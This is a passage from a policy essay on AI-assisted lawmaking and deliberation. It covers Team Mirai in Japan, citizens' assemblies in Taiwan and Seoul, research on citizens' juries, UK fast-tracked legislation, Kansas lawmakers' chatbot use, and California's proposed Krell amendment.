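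The party doesn't follow the rule strictly. In January 2026 it told the campaign group Human Rights Now (ヒューマンライツ・ナウ, 2026) that it supported legalising same-sex marriage and letting married couples keep separate surnames, both of which are contested in Japan. It gave cautious reasons, though, and promised to gather the public's views on surnames.

Lawmakers also have to vote on bills that other parties introduce, or visibly abstain. In July 2026 the other opposition parties resisted the governing coalition's bill to create a second capital. Team Mirai agreed to vote for it after the coalition added a provision on information technology (Jiji Press, *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt*, 2026). A lawmaker from a rival party complained that the inexperienced newcomers were playing into the coalition's hands.

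This was an ordinary political bargain, though perhaps a good one. The coalition wanted support in the upper house, and the party provided it in exchange for something it cared about. The party has less to trade in the lower house because the LDP holds more than two-thirds of the seats there. According to Jiji Press' *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested* (2026), Anno has acknowledged that this gives the LDP little incentive to make concessions, and would consider joining the government if asked.

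Outsiders could judge the party's method better if they could see what happened to each citizen's proposal. Team Mirai already publishes 77 internal targets for its headquarters and 97 for its lawmakers' offices, with progress ratings, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開* (2026). A similar list of proposals, with the dates when each one entered the app and when it reached the Diet or was dropped, would show how often proposals reach the Diet.

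### Outside opinions in a Seoul assembly

The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Euiyoung Kim, a political scientist at Seoul National University, organised an assembly in which fifty randomly chosen residents of one Seoul district deliberated on climate policy. Everyone else could send opinions through a website, where AI helped them express themselves clearly. AI then sorted the submissions to show which views were widely shared, drew answers from news reports and summarised the comments for the fifty members.

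The fifty members could ignore what they received, so a campaign that flooded the website would gain no votes in the assembly. It could still change which views looked popular.

At the Seoul workshop where the foundation learned about this project, attendees heard that citizens' assemblies work because their members reflect, listen and change their minds. The attendees thought AI might help more by improving that process than by adding more people to it. Seoul's software did both to some extent. The foundation reports no official response to the assembly's conclusions, so the case is more useful for learning how to inform an assembly than how to get a government to act.

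### Who set the question and who could refuse

Taiwan's ministry wrote the questions and knew which laws it wanted. This made it easier to turn the assembly's advice into law, since a minister who commissions advice is likely to have a use for it. It also meant that citizens mostly chose among options that officials had prepared. In Japan, citizens can raise any problem, but no minister has asked for the resulting advice.

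Participants in both countries had little power to reject what politicians did with their conclusions. In Japan, citizens can reject the AI's summary, but the party decides whether to submit a bill and what to trade for it. In Taiwan, citizens could reject a proposal in the questionnaire, as nearly half eventually did with the disclosure of algorithms, but only the cabinet and the legislature could reject the bill. Representative government should work this way, but both systems were weak in not making politicians explain which of the citizens' conclusions they had dropped.

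### Do political incentives defeat these tools?

Participants in the Seoul workshop's poll expected most current AI tools for cooperation to fail under real political incentives. They worried that AI becomes less useful when people want opposing things. They also firmly rejected the idea that people would be better off by 2036 if they handed decisions to AI agents.

Incentives in Taiwan mostly favoured the law, so it is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Fraud had reached a record high, nearly everyone wanted action, and much of the cost fell on foreign companies that have no vote in Taiwan. The assembly didn't have to overcome powerful domestic opposition, so its success is weak evidence that it could.

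Japan fits the prediction better. The party's method produces bills on subjects few people oppose, and its most visible deal on a contested bill came from bargaining over votes. Still, "fail" seems too strong, because a tool that gets neglected problems onto the agenda is useful even if it can't settle a dispute between parties.

David Duvenaud, an AI researcher who spoke at the workshop, expects the incentives to get worse. He argues that as AI gets better at running companies and governments, a state that answers to its citizens will fall behind one that puts growth first. These cases can't test that prediction, because all three governments still depended on people to do most of their work.

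A proper test of the poll's prediction would need a deliberation whose result the governing majority disliked, and Team Mirai could run one. By December 2025, nearly a third of its interview time had gone to a bill to reduce the number of seats in the Diet, in which every voting member has a personal interest. If citizens reached a clear conclusion on such a bill and the LDP disagreed, Team Mirai could publish the interviews and vote as its supporters wanted, but its eleven votes in the lower house could not change the outcome.

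## What is lost when deliberation is compressed

Parliaments can pass laws quickly without AI. The UK House of Commons normally leaves gaps totalling about a month between a bill's publication and its last debates, but Parliament passed the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020 in a single day, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Once AI has shortened the reading and drafting in the 100-day budget, lawmakers who want to go much faster will have to cut these gaps, along with hearings, bargaining and debate. How much is lost depends on what people use that time for.

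### Time to learn and change one's mind

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer used a citizens' jury, a small version of a citizens' assembly, to find out when people change their minds. Its 12 members spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Before and after, they ranked five options, from paving the road to closing it. According to the rankings in Niemeyer and Blamey's *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (2005), seven members ranked closure last at the start, and seven ranked it first at the end, including three who had ranked it last.

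The jurors' views changed far more in the first three days, when they visited the road and questioned witnesses, than on the fourth, when they discussed the evidence and wrote their report.

Twelve people are a small sample, and the information phase lasted three times as long as the discussion. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, ran a better test with three Scottish juries on wind farms. The 47 jurors spent one Saturday on evidence and another on discussion, two or three weeks apart, and filled in a questionnaire at the start and end of each day. Their average opinion of wind power became less favourable:

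| Topic and scale | Change on the day of evidence | Change during the break | Change on the day of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy (−12 to 12) | −3.11 | −0.02 | −0.81 |
| Wind farms in the local area (−14 to 14) | −2.36 | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| Planning of wind farms (−14 to 14) | −2.23 | −0.22 | −0.49 |

Between 76% and 87% of the net change came on the day of evidence, depending on the topic. One jury, in a town with a wind farm planned nearby, accounted for about two-thirds of that day's shift. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages.

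Neither pair of results suggests that a legislature could keep the evidence and skip the discussion. The jurors listened to the witnesses knowing that they would soon have to defend a position in front of each other, which gave them a good reason to pay attention. They also talked during the information phase. The Queensland timetable set aside four hours for jury sessions before the survey that marked the end of that phase, and the jurors had up to 20 minutes to confer before questioning each witness.

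Thompson and colleagues also describe a 2011 Irish forum that came closer to separating the effect of discussion from the effect of information. A control group received the same information packs as the participants but never met to discuss them, and its members changed their opinions less. A lawmaker who reads an AI summary alone and then votes is in much the same position.

People can change their minds without reasoning well. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) measured reasoning by comparing every pair of participants in a forum. If two people agree about the reefs, the rainforest and the needs of local residents, they should also mostly agree about the road. If they rank the options in opposite orders, something else is probably driving at least one person's choice. The resulting index is close to 1 when agreement on considerations matches agreement on options,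 and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. It rose from −0.07 to 0.49 in the Queensland jury, and it rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied. Formal discussion contributed at least as much as information did. Niemeyer also co-wrote the earlier study, which is easy to misread as treating a change of mind as proof of good reasoning.

AI can shorten the work of finding and preparing evidence. The Scottish jurors ran out of time for some questions on the first Saturday, and they received the witnesses' written answers about a week before the second. A model with access to the evidence could have drafted answers that evening for the witnesses to check. The jurors' average opinions barely changed during the break, so some of the wait may be unnecessary, though 88% of the jurors used the break to look for more information.

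The time people spend taking in evidence is much harder to shorten. On the Queensland jury's first day, the bus was late and had to turn around 10 kilometres short of its destination. The jurors got out on the steepest part of the road, in the middle of the rainforest. Niemeyer and Blamey think this accident did a lot to make the jurors take the question seriously. One juror reported learning little new there, but came away thinking that local access was not a good enough reason to damage the area. A summary could have given the jurors every fact about that slope without having the same effect.

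Overlapping the phases would also save time, since an AI system can start mapping opinions while witnesses are still testifying. But jurors who discuss a case before hearing all the evidence become biased, according to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*. Committee members are not jurors, and nobody could stop them from talking between hearings, but seeing a draft consensus before the last witness testifies could have a similar effect on them.

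Slower deliberation can also have lasting effects, which the trials of DeepMind's AI mediator did not test for. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* describes a deliberation on the European single currency after which participants still had their new knowledge three months later.

### Time for other people to notice

People outside a legislature also need time to learn that a bill exists, work out how it would affect them and agree on a response.

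In 2019 the UK government fast-tracked a bill about the failure to form a government in Northern Ireland. As it went through Parliament, MPs added provisions to extend abortion access and same-sex marriage to Northern Ireland if it had no government by October. Someone with strong views on abortion might have seen no reason to follow the original bill. The House of Lords Constitution Committee called the routine fast-tracking of Northern Ireland laws "constitutionally unacceptable" and said this bill could have started earlier and gone more slowly, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets 'constitutionally unacceptable' fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation*.

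Haste can deprive a legislature of useful objections, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives another reason to hear opponents out. *Law and Disagreement* (1999) starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and still need common laws. A law therefore demands obedience from people who think it is wrong. The legislature can't give them the result they wanted, but it can consider their objections and answer them. On this argument, opponents who had no time to make their case have a complaint even if the law is a good one.

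AI can help people notice a bill. According to the US broadcaster NPR, the US company FiscalNote sells a tool that tracks legislation and predicts which bills will pass. Such tools now mostly help clients who can pay for them. A parliament could give everyone the same service, with a free alert whenever an amendment changes the subject of a bill they follow.

A patients' association whose committee meets once a month might learn about a bill within a minute and still need five weeks to decide on a position. It could hold an emergency meeting once or twice a year, but if every bill required one, it would probably stop responding to most bills or let its paid director decide without asking the patients.

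### Time for mistakes to come to light

The House of Lords Constitution Committee examined several laws that British governments had rushed through Parliament. It considered objections including "Act in haste and repent at leisure", dominance by the executive and the inclusion of matters that weren't urgent. It concluded that governments should fast-track bills only in exceptional circumstances, according to UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009).

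Parliament later had to correct or replace some of these laws. It passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 after a series of attacks, and the committee saw the urgency as political rather than practical. The act generally required courts to have dogs of banned types destroyed, even if they had hurt nobody. In 1997 Parliament gave the courts more discretion.

The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, introduced after the attacks of September 2001, passed Britain's Parliament in about a month. It let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, which Britain's highest court ruled incompatible with human rights law in December 2004. Parliament then rushed through a replacement, the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, and replaced that in 2011. An earlier emergency law, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, remained in force in successive versions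 until 2001.

These histories are a reasonable argument for caution, but they don't show that hurried laws fail more often than others, because the committee picked controversial examples. Governments also tend to hurry in a crisis, when frightened lawmakers might write a bad law even if they took a year to do it. A fair test would compare how often legislatures amend hurried and ordinary laws on similar subjects.

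Laws passed slowly also contain mistakes. An appendix to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists bills that Parliament had hurried through since 1974, including a group that corrected problems in earlier laws. In 1983, for example, Parliament acted because lawyers worried that some common practices broke the Companies Act 1948. No realistic amount of extra debate in 1948 would have revealed a problem that took 35 years to appear.

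AI should help most with slips in the text, such as the missing words in Estonia's gambling law. It would have helped much less with the British detention power, which was deliberate. Ministers had formally opted out of part of the European Convention on Human Rights to use it, and stopping them would have required opponents with enough time and votes. Other mistakes appear only when a law is applied to real dogs and their owners, and analysis beforehand can't fully replace that experience.

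### Trust between people who have to agree

Lawmakers who bargain also learn whom they can trust. A member might drop an amendment today in return for help with another bill next month. An AI mediator could find that deal in seconds, but the member still has to trust the other side to keep its promise.

Niemeyer and colleagues provide some evidence that relationships affect the quality of reasoning. They rated the 19 forums by how much the organisers did at the outset to turn strangers into a working group. In 11 forums, participants worked out their own rules for the discussion, and the reasoning index rose by 0.20 on average. In four, a facilitator briefed participants on the rules, and the index rose by an average of 0.13. In the other four, where organisers did less, the average gain was zero. The organisers didn't assign these methods at random across all the forums, so other differences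 may explain some of the gap.

This preparation mattered most when the issue was complex. Without it, reasoning on complex issues tended to suffer when the forum directly influenced the decision. In one forum, the strongest climate sceptics began acting tactically when decision-makers were in the room, then left once they realised their view would not win. A legislature voting on a technical law is dealing with a complex issue and has direct power over the outcome.

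However, forums that lasted longer did no better. This suggests that how people use their time together matters more than the number of days, though none of the 19 forums lasted more than four days, so they are weak evidence about bills that take months. Many lawmakers also know each other already. Trust may therefore be one of the easier things to protect, since a morning spent on it seems to help a lot. Repeated haste could still reduce trust, because a party that loses three rushed votes in a month has little reason to cooperate on the fourth.

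### Lawmakers' skill and grasp of the text

Over two days in February 2026, the Kansas House of Representatives voted on 113 bills. If it sat for eight hours each day, it had about eight and a half minutes per bill. Several members told a Kansas News Service reporter that this pace was one reason they turned to chatbots.

The lawmakers interviewed for Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* disagree about whether using chatbots in their work is a good idea. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican, pastes bill text into a chatbot to find out which other states have similar laws. It has given him false information, especially about court cases, so he urges colleagues to check its work two or three times. Sean Willcott, another Republican, used AI to help write his remarks for a committee meeting about AI. He worries that people trust an answer because it sounds intelligent.

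Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat, refuses to use chatbots for this work. She reads the testimony and comes up with questions herself, and points out that the legislature already has staff to write summaries and look up figures. She thinks leaders are rushing because of limits on fundraising for statewide office during the session, and that many members use chatbots because they have no other choice.

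If she is right, the haste came before the chatbots, which only made it bearable. Any plan to save time with AI runs this risk. Lawmakers might hope to spend the saved hours thinking, but their leaders could fill those hours with more bills. Members would then spend no more time on each bill than before, and they could no longer follow the text without AI.

Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by NPR, warns of "de-skilling," in which lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, fears that they might stop thinking problems through and gradually leave that work to the tools. Both are predictions, but they are plausible because people usually learn to read statutes by struggling with a few.

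Waldron argues that members of a large assembly differ so much in background and purpose that they can't rely on a shared understanding of what they are doing. The fixed text of a bill gives them one thing to debate and vote on. If each member reads a different AI summary, they may all vote for the same bill while believing they have agreed to different things. A common summary, checked by people from both sides, would reduce this risk.

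One reply is that many lawmakers never had these skills. Staff often write their bills, and lobbyists supply text that members adopt with few changes. Coglianese himself thinks AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking. A member who asks a chatbot hard questions about a lobbyist's draft will understand it better than one who signs it unread. The same AI tool can therefore replace a lawmaker's effort or make it more productive.

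That makes it hard to write a rule. California lawmaker Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would still let lawmakers use AI for research, comparison and summaries, but would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making. Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that. A court would find it hard to check whether a member understood the bill, even though it could check whether the member voted.

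### The public's sense that the decision is theirs

In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,850 people in Germany how interested they would be in joining a public deliberation (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, drawn at random from a list of 12. Three of the six, also chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by a human.

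Interest averaged 3.95 overall and was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task. Ratings of the deliberation's quality were 0.29 points lower. These differences are modest, about 15% and 22% of a standard deviation. People tended to dislike AI summarising contributions, organising arguments and combining opinions, the tasks researchers consider most promising. They were about equally happy with AI or a human checking facts.

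The penalty was larger among people who worried about AI's risks, and it largely disappeared among those who saw more benefits or thought of AI as having human qualities. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI rather than on education or income. This would be a particular problem in an assembly about AI. If the people most worried about AI declined to join because AI ran the meetings, the remaining members would probably favour looser rules than the public does.

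The respondents read about AI but didn't use it. People who used DeepMind's mediator preferred its statements to human ones, so experience may reduce the penalty. But organisers have to recruit people before giving them that experience. The survey also covered only one country, and attitudes may have changed a good deal since early 2025. Going more slowly wouldn't remove this penalty, because it comes from the use of AI. An assembly could reduce it by offering human facilitators to those who want them, though that would slow it down somewhat.

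In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont criticises proposals that ask citizens to defer blindly to experts or a random sample of residents who have thought harder about a question. She argues that citizens have to live under the law, so they should be able to find its reasons acceptable or else contest it. Such a shortcut changes the minds of only the few people who deliberate.

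In Taiwan's assembly, for example, discussion sharply reduced support for making platforms disclose their algorithms. The rest of the country had not heard that discussion, so a law based on the participants' new view might have puzzled many people.

Voters already defer to parliaments, but they can vote a parliament out. They can't do that to a language model or a random sample of voters, even if the sample resembles them more closely than a parliament does. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, drew a public backlash after citing Google's Gemini in support of one of his positions. AI could help to spread an assembly's reasons by answering anyone's questions about them in plain language, but people across the country would still need more than an afternoon to find time to ask.

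### The case for moving faster

All these arguments are weaker if legislatures don't use their time to deliberate. Kansas legislators took 113 votes in two days, on a schedule that AI had nothing to do with. Congressional aides have searched for a bill's topic on Google just before a vote. A bill that waits eight months for floor time and then gets an hour of debate moves slowly but receives little scrutiny. If AI helped members understand the bill in that hour, they would benefit and lose almost nothing.

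Delay also helps people who benefit from the current law, because they only need to block a change at one stage. A company can pay lobbyists for as long as it takes, while volunteers get tired and drop out. Very short timetables favour organised groups too, because those groups already have amendments ready. So the people with the least money probably do best with a timetable long enough for them to notice a bill and short enough for them to stay involved.

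Choosing to wait can also harm people. Northern Ireland had been without a working government since January 2017, so same-sex couples there could not marry, although those elsewhere in the UK could. The hurried 2019 bill changed that. The Lords committee had a good point about procedure, but the couples could fairly reply that they had waited long enough.

A legislature that doesn't deliberate quickly may not get to deliberate at all. The political theorist William Scheuerman argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that liberal constitutions gave legislatures the job of making general rules slowly, for a fairly stable future, and left unexpected events to the executive. As social and economic life speeds up, there are more unexpected events, and power shifts to the executive. A legislature that keeps to its usual two-year procedure may therefore still be deliberating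 when a president settles the question after two months.

Suppose a law would prevent €2 million of harm a month, and six more months of deliberation would cut the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to 10%. Waiting would cost €12 million and reduce the chance of a flaw by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the flaw would do more than 12 / 0.2 = €60 million of damage. Estonia's gambling error cost about €4 million before parliament fixed it, far too little to justify the wait. An irreversible flaw, or one that sends innocent people to prison, could easily justify it.

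If AI allowed the same scrutiny in three months, the threshold would fall to €30 million, and careful deliberation would be worthwhile for more laws. This is a good reason to use AI to speed up the checking. But the calculation includes only the value of deliberation in finding flaws. Even if the first draft were perfect, the opponents Waldron describes would still deserve a hearing, and the citizens Lafont describes would still deserve reasons.

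## Setting a fast timetable with safeguards

A legislature that uses AI to work through text faster still has to decide how much time to give people to consider a bill. The table shows the timetable for the hypothetical 100-day bill shortened to 30 working days.

| Stage | Days in the 100-day bill | Days in the 30-day bill | Main cost of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, drafting and analysis | 40 | 4 | People have less time to check the AI's work |
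| Notice before the hearings | 20 | 7 | Some affected groups find out too late |
| Hearings, with public deliberation alongside | 15 | 5 | The committee can't call new witnesses |
| Bargaining and amendment | 15 | 8 | Parties have less time to consult their supporters |
| Debate and votes | 10 | 3 | Fewer members speak |
| Pause between final text and vote | Part of the 20 days of notice | 3 | The law starts three days later |

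AI saves at most 36 of the 70 days. The other 34 come out of the time people spend on notice, hearings, bargaining and debate.

Preparation takes four days only if AI makes all the work on text ten times faster. If 10 of the original 40 days were spent on checking that only people can do, preparation would take 13 days and the whole bill 39. Accepting the nine extra days would be better than shortening the hearings to make up for them.

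The short notice is hardest on groups run by volunteers. A month has about 21 working days, and the notice and hearings together last 12, so a patients' association whose committee meets once a month has a 43% chance of not meeting before the hearings end. The legislature could accept written comments until bargaining ends, 20 working days after it publishes the bill. Nearly every such committee would have met by then, though a comment arriving on the last day will probably change little.

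Five days is enough time to hear 20 witnesses, but not to find another expert if one of them reveals a serious problem. Taiwan's assembly met for one day, but its organisers first had to text 200,000 phone numbers, so a legislature on this timetable would need to recruit its panel of residents beforehand. The panel should deliberate on the fifth day, after hearing all the evidence.

Bargaining is shortened the least, to just over half its former time, because it depends on trust, which AI can do least to speed up. Members then debate and vote on amendments for two days, leave the text unchanged for three, and hold the final vote on day 30. If anyone changes the text during the three-day pause, the pause starts again.

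The timetable's thirty working days amount to six weeks, which the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) gives as the minimum for a consultation alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The whole timetable is too short for an ordinary bill by that standard. But a 2023 act on British nationality, which followed a court judgment, took only 28 calendar days to go from introduction to its last stage in the Lords, according to the House of Lords Library.

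### Can members still read the originals?

If the bill is 60 pages long and 20 witnesses each submit an 8-page statement, a member has 220 pages to read. At 30 pages an hour, that takes about seven hours and 20 minutes. The member could read the bill in two hours during the notice period, then spend just over an hour a day on the statements during the hearings.

Statutes are slow to read, and at ten pages an hour the bill alone would take six hours. All the reading would take more than eleven, which is still manageable over several weeks. Members could use AI summaries to decide which passages to read twice, and nobody would have to rely on a summary that the committee hadn't checked witness by witness.

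This stops working for long bills or several bills at once. The 1,484-page US defence bill would take 49 hours even at the faster speed, and four bills like the one above would take 29 hours. Outside groups would run out of time sooner than members. JUSTICE, a British law reform group, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee's 2009 inquiry that small organisations often cover several bills at once, so rushing one bill also weakens public scrutiny of the others. A legislature should therefore limit both the length of a 30-day bill and how many it considers at once.

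### When to allow a fast track

That inquiry produced the most useful set of rules for a fast-track procedure. The committee recommended that a minister who wants to hurry a bill justify the speed when introducing it, in a separate debate from the one on the bill. The minister would answer eight questions, including why each part of the bill is urgent, how outsiders have been able to influence it, and whether existing law would be enough. The bill would normally contain a sunset clause, so that it expired on a set date unless Parliament renewed or replaced it.

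In its 2025 standards, the committee accepts fast-tracking only in exceptional and urgent circumstances, and considers it inappropriate for changes meant to be permanent. This would be a good rule for the 30-day bill. A legislature could pass a temporary law in 30 days and then write a permanent one without cutting any human steps. With AI doing the text work ten times faster, the permanent law would take 64 days, so both would fit well within a year.

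The word "exceptional" is the weak point. Parliament fast-tracked 15 bills on Northern Ireland between 1995 and 2009, according to the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*. If AI makes technology move much faster, ministers could honestly call most technology bills urgent, and the exception would become the normal procedure. A limit on the number of 30-day bills would force ministers to choose which bills to fast-track.

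### Preparing before the clock starts

A legislature can do much of the work before anyone needs the law. It can approve its AI tools, recruit the public panel and write standby bills, such as one that lets a regulator order a dangerous product off the market. Members could debate that bill while there is no emergency and pass it quickly if such a product appeared.

Britain's experience shows how this can go wrong. The Home Office drew up plans for anti-terrorism powers in 1973 and revealed them only after the bombings of 1974. Clive Walker, a law professor, told the committee that he objected to the secrecy and to ministers producing the plans when Parliament was least vigilant, but not to the preparation itself. After the Omagh bombing in 1998, ministers used an emergency bill to create an offence they had long wanted, conspiring to commit crimes abroad. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior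 civil servant, said the temptation to add "one or two things from the back pocket" was nearly irresistible.

A legislature can reduce the temptation by publishing its standby bills. When ministers introduce the real bill, ordinary comparison software can mark everything they have added, and ministers then need to explain each addition. A company could use the published bill to look for a way around it, but critics would have the same chance to find the gap first.

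### Stating a reason for haste

On Saturday 12 April 2025, the UK Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day to stop the Chinese owners of British Steel from shutting its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe. The government published the bill less than two hours before the debates began, according to Ghazi's *Anything but Ironclad*.

By then the explanatory notes for a fast-tracked bill had to answer 14 questions, including why it had no sunset clause and why it had no arrangements for later review. The notes for the steel bill confirmed that it had neither but gave no reasons. Baroness Laing, a member of the Constitution Committee, complained about this in her speech (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Laing of Elderslie contributions to the Steel Industry*, 2025), but Parliament passed the bill that day.

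A duty to give reasons is therefore weak unless somebody can reject a bad reason. The Lords can, because a standing order from 1715 prevents them from taking two stages of a bill on the same day, and a government that wants to go faster has to ask them to suspend it. But the Leader of the Lords told the 2009 inquiry that the motion to suspend the order usually just goes through, and a witness from JUSTICE couldn't recall Parliament refusing any request to speed up a bill in 20 or 30 years.

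A stricter rule might require two-thirds of members to approve the 30-day timetable. The opposition could then block that timetable for tactical reasons, but the government could still pass the bill under the ordinary one.

### Disclosing AI use and naming who is responsible

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, recommends in *Risks and challenges for parliaments* that parliaments set rules for disclosing AI use in lawmaking, have experts validate what AI produces, and keep the whole system auditable. France's National Assembly has adopted a similar charter. Its staff must verify all AI-assisted work before using it and tell members that AI was involved, according to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026).

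Disclosure fails if it becomes a standard line at the bottom of every document, because readers learn nothing from "AI assisted with this text" once everyone uses AI for something. A useful note would name the tool, the task and whoever checked the result, and link to the unedited AI output. Many parliaments couldn't write such a note today. The IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) reports that most of those polled at a conference in November 2025 were at an early stage, often using AI informally without any policy. The UK House of Commons keeps no record of whether its drafting staff use AI.

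Someone also has to be responsible for each text, or people will blame each other for its mistakes, as they did over Estonia's casino tax. Putting a name on the document would prevent that argument, but signing could become a formality. A staff member who signs 40 AI-drafted amendments in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, and would mostly be there to take the blame. The committee could instead question a named member about the policy and a named lawyer about the wording, in public and without a chatbot to help them. If both expect those questions, they will probably read the text first.

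The IPU also advises parliaments to be extremely cautious about putting AI into core legislative systems, and the four days of preparation put it there. The IPU (2024) suggests starting with small pilot projects. A legislature could do this by running the 30-day preparation alongside a few ordinary bills. If the AI-assisted version missed problems that people found over the following months, the legislature would learn this without having passed a bad law.

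### Equal tools for the opposition

A fast timetable favours whoever has the better tools, because the other side has less time to catch up. The IPU recommends fair access to AI across parliament. At its 2026 webinar, a participant from Norway's parliament worried that politically affiliated advisers may become much more skilled than members at using AI agents.

Wilson, who trains congressional staff, reports in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the US House often takes more than a year to approve a new tool and never formally responds to some applications. At that pace, a bill on a 30-day timetable could pass long before the software for reading it was approved. Wilson proposes quicker reviews for low-risk tools and full reviews for those that handle sensitive data.

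Even if everyone gets the same chatbot, a ministry still has its own data and experienced drafters, and it may have worked on the bill for a year before the 30 days begin. The opposition therefore needs the ministry's data, some of the drafting lawyers' time, and a private workspace where the majority's staff can't see its questions. It should also be free to use a different model, because if both sides rely on the same one, they may miss the same flaw.

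### Sunset clauses and later review

In Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hunt, an opposition peer, accepted that the minister needed the bill's powers but asked whether they should be permanent. He and a colleague proposed sunset clauses. The minister promised to update Parliament every four sitting weeks and to hold a fuller debate before October, and the Lords never voted on the proposals. Ghazi points out that these promises created no legal duty.

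The business secretary had said he didn't want the powers for a minute longer than necessary. Fourteen months later, in June 2026, MPs were considering a new steel bill that would repeal the act, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. The new bill did have a sunset clause, and the Lords tightened it so that ministers could extend it only in increments, Westminster Brief reports. This is a point in favour of a slower second bill, since peers had time to win the kind of safeguard they missed the first time.

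A sunset clause can also fail through routine renewal. Britain's anti-terrorism act of 1974 was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament kept renewing it and moved many of its provisions into a permanent law in 2000. Brice Dickson, a law professor, told the 2009 inquiry that the renewal debates did little because they were short, MPs received little evidence of how the government had used the powers, and official reviewers didn't consider whether ordinary law could do the same job. Lord Baker, a former home secretary, still valued the debates because they made Parliament discuss terrorism every year.

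Heavy use of sunset clauses would make routine renewal more likely. If a legislature passes ten laws a year that each expire after two years, then from the third year it will have ten old laws to reconsider as well as ten new ones to write. If it runs out of time, it will probably renew the old ones in a batch. It could avoid this by letting a law lapse unless a committee has published evidence on how the law has worked. The law should specify what evidence officials must record, because nobody can collect it afterwards.

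Temporary laws also create uncertainty. A company may hesitate to buy expensive safety equipment to comply with a rule that could expire in two years. The Constitution Committee's approach allows for this by letting a minister leave out the sunset clause if they explain why. But a minister can easily skip the explanation, as the steel bill's notes show.

### The Krell amendment

Maggy Krell's proposed constitutional amendment, due for introduction on 7 December 2026, would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. According to NPR, the amendment would go into Article IV of California's constitution, which governs the legislature, and would need approval from two-thirds of each chamber before going to the voters.

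Who wrote a bill's text is poor evidence of who decided what it should say. Suppose one legislator asks a chatbot how long tenants should have to appeal and writes its answer, "10 days," into a bill by hand without thinking about it further. Another settles a policy after months of hearings, then has AI draft the bill and checks every sentence. Software that detects AI-written text would flag only the second bill.

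Records of each legislator's prompts would be better evidence, but they would show only what the AI suggested, not how carefully anyone considered it. A court would also have to decide whose judgement counts. An ordinary California bill needs at least 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. If the sponsor copied a chatbot and the other 61 members who voted for the bill studied it closely, it seems wrong to say AI made the decision.

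Since people always cast the votes, a court could read the amendment so narrowly that it never applied. A broad reading would put at risk any law with an AI-drafted clause that nobody had discussed, and companies would use it to attack laws they disliked. Law professor Ryan Calo says a limit on AI has to be precise about what it forbids and to whom.

A precise definition is difficult to write because the technology keeps changing. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) recounts in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the European Commission's original proposal for its AI Act listed the techniques the law would cover and didn't mention generative AI. The final act has a much broader definition. California could copy it, but it might also cover the tools Krell wants to allow for comparing and summarising laws.

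The penalty might also discourage legislators from disclosing that they used AI, since disclosure would give the law's opponents their first piece of evidence, while a legislator who kept quiet would be fairly safe. The amendment could then undermine disclosure, which is a less burdensome safeguard and probably a more effective one.

A procedural rule would be easier to enforce. California's constitution already requires the legislature to publish the final text of a bill 72 hours before the vote, except in an emergency, and a court can check that by looking at the dates. Krell's amendment could also require lawmakers to publish a record of how they used AI and name a member who has to answer questions about the text. Neither requirement would prove that anyone had thought hard about the bill. Krell also hopes to start a public conversation about AI's role in society, and a campaign over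 the amendment might start one even if no court ever applied the amendment.

### Tests an observer could apply

A journalist or opposition researcher can look for signs that a legislature has been bypassed without knowing what any member was thinking.

| Question | How to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Could members read the final text? | Divide its pages by 30 and compare the result with the hours before the vote | Reading takes longer than the time available |
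| Could affected people respond? | Ask a sample of groups when they first heard of the bill | Most heard after the deadline for comments |
| Did objections get an answer? | Compare the first and last versions, and look for replies to the main objections | No changes and no replies |
| Do members understand the bill? | Ask a few from each party to explain its main clause, and the best objection to it, without AI | They can't, or their accounts conflict |
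| Could anyone refuse? | Count the AI drafts that people rejected and the requests for haste that failed | None over many bills |
| Who makes the later decisions? | List the powers that the law gives to ministers or agencies | They can settle the main question without another vote |

One bad answer doesn't prove much, because a good bill may need no changes, and members may reject few drafts because the drafts are good. Several bad answers on the same bill, or the same bad answer on every bill, would be hard to explain as innocent.

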